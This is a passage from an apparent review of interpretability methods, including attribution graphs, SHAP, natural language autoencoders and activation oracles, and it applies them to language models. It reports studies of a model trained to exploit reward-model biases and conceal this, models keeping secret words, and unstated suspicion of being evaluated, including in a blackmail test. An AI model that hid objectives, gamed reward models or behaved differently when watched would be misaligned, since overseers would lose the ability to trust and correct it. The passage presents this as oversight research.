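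In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much better agreement for language models. They studied agents that store facts from conversations, using four Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The replacement model's most likely next token, a word or piece of a word, matched the original's on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions was below 0.003.

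These figures are not comparable with the 0.784. Mao and colleagues do not specify whether they added the error terms back for this test. If they did, the replacement model should closely match the original by construction. They also compared predictions for only a single token, which in one of the agent's operations is a choice between "ADD", "UPDATE", "DELETE" and "NONE". A replacement model could get that choice right despite errors that would be obvious in a picture.

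### The attribution graph

An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, each error term and each word of the prompt, with further nodes for the possible outputs. An edge records how much one node adds to another:

contribution = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The weight depends on the direction the source feature adds, the frozen attention patterns, and the direction the target responds to. Apart from a constant, the contributions to a target add up exactly to its value. As with integrated gradients, this additive completeness guarantees little, because the sum can be exact even when much of it comes from nodes that nobody can interpret.

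The full graph is too large to read. In *DifFRACT*, a graph for a feature in the image part of the model starts with about 10,000 nodes. The software first merges nodes that represent the same feature at different positions, which leaves 900 to 1,000. Merging can hide a feature that pushes the target up at one position and down at another, because the two effects cancel. The software then keeps the features and inputs that carry 80% of the influence on the target, and the edges that carry 98% of the remaining influence.

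After this pruning, features accounted for 46% of the target's value on average. Error nodes accounted for 30%, including contributions from features that the search had not traced further back. Another 12% came directly from the input, and the rest was lost in pruning. In graphs for features in the text part, features accounted for 84%.

For language models, *Circuit Tracing* measures a graph's coverage with two scores. Birardi and Paulo apply them to diagrams in which some features have been sorted into named groups:

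- Completeness looks at each node in the diagram and asks what share of its incoming influence comes from grouped features. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.
- Replacement is the share of the influence running from the prompt to the output that passes through grouped features.

Replacement is usually a stricter score than completeness. Suppose an output gets 80% of its influence from a named feature, that feature gets 80% of its influence from an earlier named feature, and the earlier feature gets 80% from the word "Dallas", with error nodes supplying the other 20% each time. Completeness is then 0.8, but replacement is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, because influence from an error node can't be traced back to the prompt.

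For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's graph of Gemma-2-2B contained 1,182 of about 2.5 million available features. Their software sorted 458 of them into eight groups, with names such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". They compared the result with a human-made diagram for the same prompt.

| Diagram | Features | Named groups | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
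| Grouped automatically | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

In the hand-made diagram, 70% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through unnamed components. With more than 20 times as many features, the share is still 47%. Readers can't tell this from a path that runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin, so the scores should appear next to the diagram.

Both scores also leave out whatever determined the attention patterns. In the Dallas prompt, the words "capital" and "state" may affect which earlier positions the model draws on when it reaches "is". The graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to "is", but not why the model attended to "Dallas", and this would be true even if both scores were perfect. Unlike the completeness criterion for circuits described earlier, the scores are calculated without removing anything from the model.

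### Swapping Dallas for another city

Testing whether the named groups affect the answer requires changing them in the original model. Birardi and Paulo began with prompts of the same form about 49 other states. In each, they suppressed the features named after the original city, state and capital and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, letting attention respond freely to the change. The swap succeeded if the model then named Austin as the capital.

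| Features changed | Successful swaps out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 |
| Groups made by hand for Dallas, automatic groups for the other state | 38 |
| Random features, same number in each layer | 0 |
| Most influential features, whatever their names | 6 |

The features' names are informative, since choosing features by influence alone hardly worked. The small diagram did almost as well as the large one, even though its replacement score was 0.30. A diagram can therefore include features that control an answer while omitting most of the computation that normally produces it.

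The swaps are weaker evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. Birardi and Paulo tried every combination of the city, state and capital groups and counted a swap as a success if any combination worked. If amplifying the "Austin" group alone makes the model answer "Austin", the model may not have needed the state at all. They also multiplied the amplified features by 20 by default and searched for another multiplier when that failed. Amplification this strong can show that a feature is able to produce an answer, but not that it did so in the unmodified model.

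The success rate also varied with the subject of the prompt. Across all pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps succeeded. The rate was 77.8% for prompts about the author of a book with a given character, 41.7% for the founder of the company behind a product and 18.9% for the first name of a painter. With random features, the rate never exceeded 7.6%.

### What a feature's name means

Most feature names are based on two kinds of evidence. Hanna and Ameisen look at the texts on which a feature is most active and at the vocabulary items whose probability it directly raises or lowers. These vocabulary items show only part of the feature's effect. Naming by hand is slow, and Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph.

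Language models can write the labels instead. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-4 texts that activated a single neuron (one number in an activation) and had it write a label for that neuron. GPT-4 then used the label to predict how active the neuron would be on other texts, and the label's score measured how closely the predictions followed the real values. Later methods often use an easier test, in which a language model reads the label and several passages and tries to pick those that activate the feature.

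Both tests measure whether a label predicts activity. Suppose the fraud model has a feature that is active on stiff, translated English, and someone labels it "translated text". The feature might raise the suspicion of fraud, or it might help the model parse unusual word order and have no effect on the verdict. The label would get the same excellent score in both cases, but the kettle buyer needs to know which is true.

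Birardi and Paulo cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that these label scores can be similarly high for trained language models and for models with random parameters. A feature of a random model may well respond to a recognisable kind of text, but the model has not learned to do anything useful with the feature.

Birardi and Paulo named one feature in the Dallas graph "Say (capital)" because it seems to promote a coming word rather than detect one already there. On the Dallas prompt, the feature is active at the word "is", so someone looking only at that prompt might label it "the word 'is'". Birardi and Paulo ran several related prompts and found it active on "is", "the" and "as", in each case just before the word "capital". Their software checks every feature this way, using four or five extra prompts for a typical graph.

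A feature's name can be correct and still leave out what the feature does in a particular computation. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". The larger models have a feature for "accountant" that is already active at "is". Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" on the prompts that needed it. Multiplying the features by five on prompts the model had got wrong made "an" much more likely.

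They then repeated the changes while holding all other features fixed, and the effects were much weaker. The "accountant" feature therefore acts largely through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". When they amplified such planning features in ordinary prose, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom wrote "a" or "an" as a result. The label "accountant" alone would give a reader no reason to expect an effect on the article, let alone one that depends on the surrounding text.

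### SHAP on top of features

Another approach treats features as the inputs to an attribution method instead of tracing a graph. One such method, SHAP, divides the credit for an output among the inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether SHAP's scores match the features' causal effects, using GPT-2 small, sentences from film reviews and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features from one layer.

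SHAP needs an output to explain, so the researchers trained small classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the features. SHAP then scored how much each feature contributed to a classifier's decision. To measure the real effects, the researchers changed features inside GPT-2 and recorded how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifted. Agreement on importance means that features with larger scores had larger effects, and agreement on direction means that the scores also predicted which word the change favored. The figures are rank correlations over 116 features.

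| Score for each feature | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP on a linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| The linear classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP on a small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |

SHAP's agreement on importance was modest but statistically significant, while its agreement on direction was not distinguishable from zero. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with random sets of 20 features, even the results for importance were not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

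Part of the failure on direction comes from averaging. For the linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the sign of that difference is mostly due to chance. The weights alone predicted direction better than any other score. SHAP scores for individual sentences also did better than the averages. Among active features in the linear case, their correlation was 0.14, which is still low, compared with −0.31 for the averages.

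A more basic mismatch is that SHAP explained the classifier, but the test measured GPT-2. A feature can help the classifier recognise positive reviews even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose the next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this test because people want to use such scores to explain the language model. But a correct account of the classifier could fail it, so the result doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed the classifier.

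They also compared SHAP with integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. On the small neural network, the methods' results correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more strongly than with the measured effects. The methods could share the same errors, so an engineer who got similar rankings from all three might mistake that agreement for confirmation.

Absences were especially hard to detect. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, about as good as guessing. This matters for explaining decisions because a shop may refuse a claim when something, such as a photograph, is missing.

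### Where the diagrams have been useful

Features can point to changes that are hard to find from inputs and outputs alone. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for a white one. In Mazur and colleagues' graph, features for "stop sign" push a "red" feature up while features for the requested colour push it down, and the first group often wins. They tested this account on eight prompts with unusual colours, generating 30 pictures of each:

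| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and three that are often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over the simpler choice was not statistically significant for colour, but suppressing the graph's features ruined fewer objects. It still destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures for "a blue strawberry on a white plate", presumably because redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable.

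Features can also reveal an ability that a model's outputs suggest it lacks. Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often wrote "a" where they needed "an", but Hanna and Ameisen found features in them for planning the next word. Amplifying these features corrected many of the mistakes.

Mao and colleagues used features to find which operation had failed when an agent with a memory gave a wrong answer. The agent may have failed to store a fact, corrupted it in an update or misread it when answering. For each operation, they removed 30 characteristic features during the final answer and measured how far the answer's probability fell. They attributed the failure to the operation with the largest fall. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this method identified the correct operation in 76.2% of 193 failures, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the agent's execution record.

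The two methods differ by about six cases, and the correct answers came partly from another language model, which agreed with people 79% to 84% of the time, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Accuracy was lower for the other models, at 57.1% with 4 billion parameters and 70.4% with 14 billion. But the method needs no labelled examples and uses evidence that the execution record lacks, so an engineer could use it alongside the record.

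An empty graph may mean that the method missed the computation. In the smallest Qwen-3 model, Mao and colleagues found no circuit for storing facts or for answering from memory, although the agent answered 34% of questions correctly. They define "no detectable signal" as no effect through the MLPs they traced, with attention held fixed. The model could therefore be doing this work in attention, or spreading it across more than the ten features they removed. They saw evidence of such spreading in the 8-billion-parameter model, where removing 100 features instead of ten increased the measured effect on storing facts from 0.224 to 0.358.

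Circuit tracing gives no clear explanation for many prompts. Knowledge Atlas, an online summary of the research, reports that the method gives satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts, and describes it as good for exploration but not for processing prompts in bulk. Published diagrams therefore come disproportionately from prompts on which the method worked. A customer whose claim was refused needs an explanation of that particular decision, and for most claims the engineer might have to rerun the model with the date or the wording changed instead.

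## Language models that translate internal states into sentences

A feature's label is only a word or phrase, so an engineer has to piece together many labels to learn what one activation contains. A verbalizer, which is a language model trained to turn another model's activations into sentences, does this in one step. If the refund shop had saved the fraud model's activations, an engineer could pass one to a verbalizer and might read that the delivery date is wrong and that the writer is probably not a native English speaker. She would still need to know whether those sentences are true, and whether either fact led to the verdict.

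### How a natural language autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a list of features and then rebuilds it from them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use ordinary English in place of the features. Their autoencoder has two parts, each made from a copy of the language model under study:

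- The verbalizer is a full copy. Its prompt asks it to describe an activation, which a program inserts in place of the numbers that would normally represent one word of the prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
- The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activation.

Training aims to minimize the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ is the estimate. This quantity, the squared error, is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of h and ĥ.

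The reconstructor learns through small adjustments that move its estimate closer to the activation. The verbalizer's output is a choice of words, which can't be adjusted gradually, so it learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

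Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Each autoencoder reads one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and describes one position in the text at a time.

### What the variance score means

The standard score is again variance explained, here written as a fraction (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

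Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The score measures distance, so a score of 0.7 means that 30% of the variation is unrecovered, not that 30% of the facts are missing from the description or that 30% of its sentences are false. A fact that determines the fraud model's verdict may account for very little of that distance. The missing 30% could be noise that the fraud model never uses, or it could include the only trace of the customer's odd English. Delisle and Tan's finding about sparse autoencoders also applies here, since a few directions with a lot of variation can dominate any score of this kind.

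The text also doesn't have to state everything the reconstructor recovers. If a description mentions a Korean historical chronicle, the reconstructor can add the formal style and dates that usually go with one. And the score doesn't cover information at other layers or positions in the model.

### Why the descriptions are readable

The squared error can be low even if the text is unreadable or false. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, or the verbalizer could copy the original text so that the reconstructor can recompute the activation from it. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up.

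Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model is probably "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. The warm start alone gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then apply reinforcement learning, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting from its earlier way of writing.

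The warm start and the penalty make the descriptions readable. But Claude receives only the text, not the activation, so the verbalizer is first trained to describe activations using another model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

They checked for a private code by rewriting the descriptions without changing their meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning. But the writing got steadily worse during training, and they think a private code would probably emerge if training went on long enough.

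### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. The engineer could ask it, "Does the model think the writer is a native speaker?" To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they know. For example, they can tell an assistant to bring up quantum mechanics, take an activation from later in the conversation, and train the oracle to say what the assistant will talk about.

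This makes oracles convenient for an engineer who knows what she is looking for. But researchers rarely know a model's unstated beliefs or intentions, so they can train an oracle on only a few questions about them and have to hope that it generalises. The question can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian might guess from the question. An autoencoder's verbalizer isn't given a question, so its mention of Russian is better evidence.

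Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about making brand names memorable. Training on a single, narrow set of questions probably made these problems worse.

### A model that answered in Russian

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the verbalizer's descriptions had mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", an obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to have inferred from slight and misleading cues that the user was not a native English speaker, much as the fraud model reacts to the kettle buyer's wording.

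The same pattern appeared in four more conversations, with replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Each time, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and hardly ever any other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

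This is a success, but the verbalizer may not have been needed to come up with the hypothesis. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes. Opus 4.1 included faulty training data of this kind in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. In three other case studies, each model named the right cause in its first three guesses in at least eight of ten attempts. The descriptions could still help an engineer choose between such guesses.

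### Editing a description to change the output

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit several times, which suggests that the model has planned the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in four steps:

1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
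2. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations.
3. They subtracted one from the other to get the direction of the change.
4. They added a scaled version of this direction to the model's real activation at the line break and let the model continue.

This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common endings. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. A more direct test replaced the real activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

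The edit might have worked only because it promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, even though the edit added no request for an odd number. But the model's preference for even numbers was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

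### Suspicions that a model does not mention

Developers test models for harmful behaviour, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this suspicion in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. They took descriptions from 50 random positions in each response and counted the response if at least one description indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated.

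More than 5% of responses met this standard in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. By comparison, the method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. Making the evaluation prompts more realistic either lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

The rate is useful for comparing conditions but doesn't measure how strongly a model believes anything. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's own writing did, partly because the 50 positions often missed the relevant passage.

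### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the autoencoder in an auditing game, in which an investigator has to discover what researchers have secretly trained a model to do. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on text about a fictional Oxford study. According to the study, the reward models that score answers during training share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

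The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to establish that the target knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. Agents with the autoencoder could do this without seeing any of the target's training data. A sparse autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also trained only on general text, did not reliably help.

The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all of the target's training data. But agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included those about the fictional study, did well without the autoencoder and gained nothing from it. Agents with the autoencoder also didn't find significantly more of the individual biases than agents without it. An autoencoder trained on a later layer described some biases but never connected them to reward models.

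The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the fictional study. When it mentioned the study, some of the information could have come from its own parameters instead of the activation. Using that knowledge is harmless if the aim is to find out what someone trained a model to do, but it matters more if the aim is to explain why the model gave one particular answer.

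### False details

The descriptions contain many confabulations, which are fluent claims that the original text shows to be false. For the carrot rhyme, the verbalizer invented an opening line that wasn't in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text never mentions.

Most false claims are related to the topic. With Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of those about named people, places or works and 24% of those about finer details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

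Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for themes and giving more weight to statements that recur at several positions, since these were more often true. They could establish this only for statements about the input text, which anyone can check, and had no comparable test for statements about what the model believes or plans. An engineer at the shop could catch a description that gives the wrong delivery date by rereading the customer's claim. A sentence about why the fraud model distrusts the customer might be just as unreliable, but she couldn't check it that way.

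### The argument that reconstruction only identifies

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction says little about whether a description is faithful. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A description is faithful if the role it assigns to an activation is the role that the activation actually plays in producing the output.
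2. The reconstruction test judges a description only by how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
3. To get close, the description has to identify the activation, meaning that it picks it out from others. It doesn't have to say what the activation does.
4. A false statement about the activation's role therefore costs nothing if it leaves the rebuilt activation where it was. If it does move the rebuilt activation, the score depends on where it moves to, and not on whether the statement is true.
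5. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the text contains enough to identify the activation, but leaves open whether it describes the activation's role correctly.

Suppose a verbalizer describes an activation of the fraud model as "stiff, translated English, which the model treats as a sign of fraud". The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from "stiff, translated English" alone. If the rest of the description said instead that the model was making allowances for a foreign customer, the rebuilt activation might be just as close to the original, but the engineer would draw the opposite conclusion.

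The rabbit and reward experiments look like counterexamples, because changing a word in the description changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word only pointed the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. The experiment on the model showed that this region affects the rhyme, whereas the reconstruction score would have been equally high for a word that identified the region but misdescribed it. They add that the reward experiment does not show that the model holds a belief about rewards. The activation could instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the edit would have the same effect.

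This reply seems right about the score, which is what the argument is about. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing a clause and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it stays the same, the score doesn't support the clause. If it changes, an engineer can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the clause predicts.

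They acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend independent checks and used them in every case study. But they worry that such checks are hardest to find where people most want the tool, such as when people suspect that a model has a hidden goal. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. The experiments on evaluations show that the activations differ in some way between tests and ordinary use, but the difference might represent the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

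### True and false descriptions in direct comparison

One objection to the fourth premise is that true claims tend to help the reconstructor, so the score should favour truth on average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence for this when they deleted single claims from descriptions, since removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the text also increased the error more than removing unrelated ones, though both effects were noisy. The second effect is what one would expect if closeness to the topic helps reconstruction.

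*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the same question more directly by using a reconstructor to rank competing descriptions of an activation. The reconstructor ranked the activation's own description above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was identical except for one false claim, the reconstructor ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7%, this second result is compatible with guessing.

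The false claims in this test were about the conversation. Such information helps to identify the activation, yet a single detail had little effect. The test also treated the verbalizer's own description as true, although it may have contained errors. Denamganaï's paper is a draft based on one autoencoder, and it does not test claims about the model's own processing.

### Starting from false descriptions

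If reconstruction favoured true descriptions strongly enough, it should correct a verbalizer that had learned to write false ones. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. They trained one autoencoder with the usual warm start and another with a warm start that used deliberately false descriptions written by Claude. Claude later judged how many of each verbalizer's claims were accurate, giving partial credit.

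| Warm start | Variance explained, before and after reinforcement learning | Accurate claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with nearly the same score, but one made about ten times as many accurate claims as the other. An engineer who looked only at the score would have no reason to prefer either verbalizer. Reinforcement learning barely corrected the false descriptions and made the ordinary ones less accurate.

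The false descriptions contained some accurate information, which may explain part of this result. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it invented everything else, and the reconstructor depends most on the passage about that word. An autoencoder trained only on these final passages reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the topic in ways that the reconstructor could learn to use.

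Training did remove useless text. In another version, every description in the warm start ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and the verbalizer dropped it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A constant sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart, but a false claim can help if it varies with the text.

All this supports Šekrst and Geld, but the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. The researchers used a small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and their verbalizer made far fewer accurate claims than with Opus 4.6. The accuracy figures are also for claims about the input text, so they do not directly measure whether a description gets an activation's role right.

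### What improves with more training

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked how useful descriptions were over 500 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, averaging results over 12 training runs with four versions of the method. Results on every test improved sharply in the first 100 steps, then diverged.

| Test of the descriptions | After the first 100 steps |
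|---|---|
| Reveal a secret word that the model has learned to hide | Kept improving for most of training |
| Name a concept that researchers added to the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| Mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem | Declined |
| Indicate when the author of a book passage was writing | Declined |
| Indicate the age of a blog's author | Stayed flat |
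| Show whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Stayed flat |

The declines happened while reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may replace information that helps an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor more. Where scores stayed flat, the activations may contain little of the relevant information. Where scores kept improving, the verbalizer may still have been learning to report information that improves reconstruction.

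They also reduced false claims by using another language model to reward accurate claims and penalise false ones in a final 50 steps of training. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, with little effect on the other tests, except that the verbalizer named an added concept less often. When they used the same reward from the start, the descriptions became vague, because a verbalizer can avoid errors by saying very little.

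In one of their results, Qwen3-8B identified the native language of essay writers more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays. A model's activations can therefore contain information about a writer that the model does not report when asked. The shop might learn in this way that the fraud model had identified the kettle buyer's first language, but not whether this affected the verdict.

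### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help someone predict what would have changed a model's behaviour. They needed unusual behaviours with known causes, so they built a pipeline to find them:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Another language model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
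3. An agent edits the prompt in different ways, collects 30 new answers for each edit and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A further check scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code. In 26 of 30 answers, it said that a function called with 10 and 2 returns values from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. The original names had apparently led the model to assume a range without working through the arithmetic.

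Each experiment became a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The true claims came from edits that had changed it by at least 50 points, and the false ones from edits that had changed it by at most 15 points. Because these changes were measured, the correct answers did not depend on the agent's explanation being right.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the conversation. In the other conditions, it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The table gives the chance that a predictor rated a random true claim more likely than a random false one, for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Guessing would score 0.5.

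| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini a considerably worse predictor. The tools also didn't help when the model under study was Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool uses and the number of positions the tools described, and had another model improve the instructions overnight, but none of this helped. Three of the four researchers had worked on the original natural language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want this result.

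### What the descriptions left out

The predictors did use the tools, and this changed their answers. With the autoencoder, Opus 4.8 reversed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

In one case, the descriptions were misleading. Gemma had to call a tool for a streaming site and supplied the channel name "xqc", although the user had not named a channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of another tool. The descriptions instead suggested that the model was thinking of famous streamers, which was plausible because xqc is one. Without the descriptions, the predictor correctly expected that changing the default would change the answer, but it got this wrong when given them.

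The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%) had any description stating that one caused the other. Describing every position instead of the ones the predictor chose raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

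Šekrst and Geld worried that a verbalizer could misstate an activation's role without lowering its score. These results suggest that verbalizers seldom state the role, so the reader has to infer it. If a description of the fraud model mentioned translated English and suspected fraud, the engineer might well assume that the translated English led to the suspicion. She would be right in the kettle buyer's case, but the same description could fit a claim where only the date mattered.

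### Why similar tools help in auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers have usually trained an unusual behaviour into the target, which tends to leave noticeable traces. For example, some models learn to keep a particular word secret. An auditor can often find the word by looking for a concept that is active at the start of the model's reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. Likewise, if a user asks for an omelette recipe and the description mentions biases in reward models, the auditor has a strong clue without working out how the two are connected.

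Nobody had planted the behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues collected, and their causes were usually visible in the prompt, as the names "max" and "min" were. A tool that reports that the model has detected these names adds little, because the predictor needs to know whether they caused the mistake. The refund case is of this second kind, since the odd English is already in the claim.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the missing link. A single activation may not contain it, so an engineer would have to examine the model's parameters or trace its circuits. The activations may instead contain it, but current tools fail to report it or need better instructions. Bazzani and Mossing's test with misleading hints also concerns what caused an answer, and its results stayed about the same under every change they made to the autoencoder. They too think activations may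 hold little information of this kind.

The study's limits could hide some benefit. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because an intervention would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Nobody knows how far above 0.81 even a perfect explanation could raise the score. All the behaviours also had causes that a simple edit could reveal, so an engineer could have tested them without a verbalizer. Karvonen and colleagues still see the result as a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested caused a model to behave well.

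Training models on the outcomes of the experiments worked better. Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model learned to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, about as well as Opus 4.8 could from the conversation alone. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were both trained on the same examples about one of them, the other model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The training had apparently taught them general patterns in how the model behaves, and there was no sign that either used special access to its own internal state.

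## A model's own account of its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is easy to obtain because nobody has to examine the model's activations or train a second model to produce it. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, it can be part of what causes the answer, because the model reads its own earlier words as it produces each new one.

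Suppose the refund shop has its fraud model reason in writing before each verdict. For the kettle buyer's claim, the model writes that the delivery date does not match the carrier's record and that such a mismatch is a serious warning sign, then flags the claim. The text doesn't mention her English, although the model would have passed the same claim if it had been written in ordinary English.

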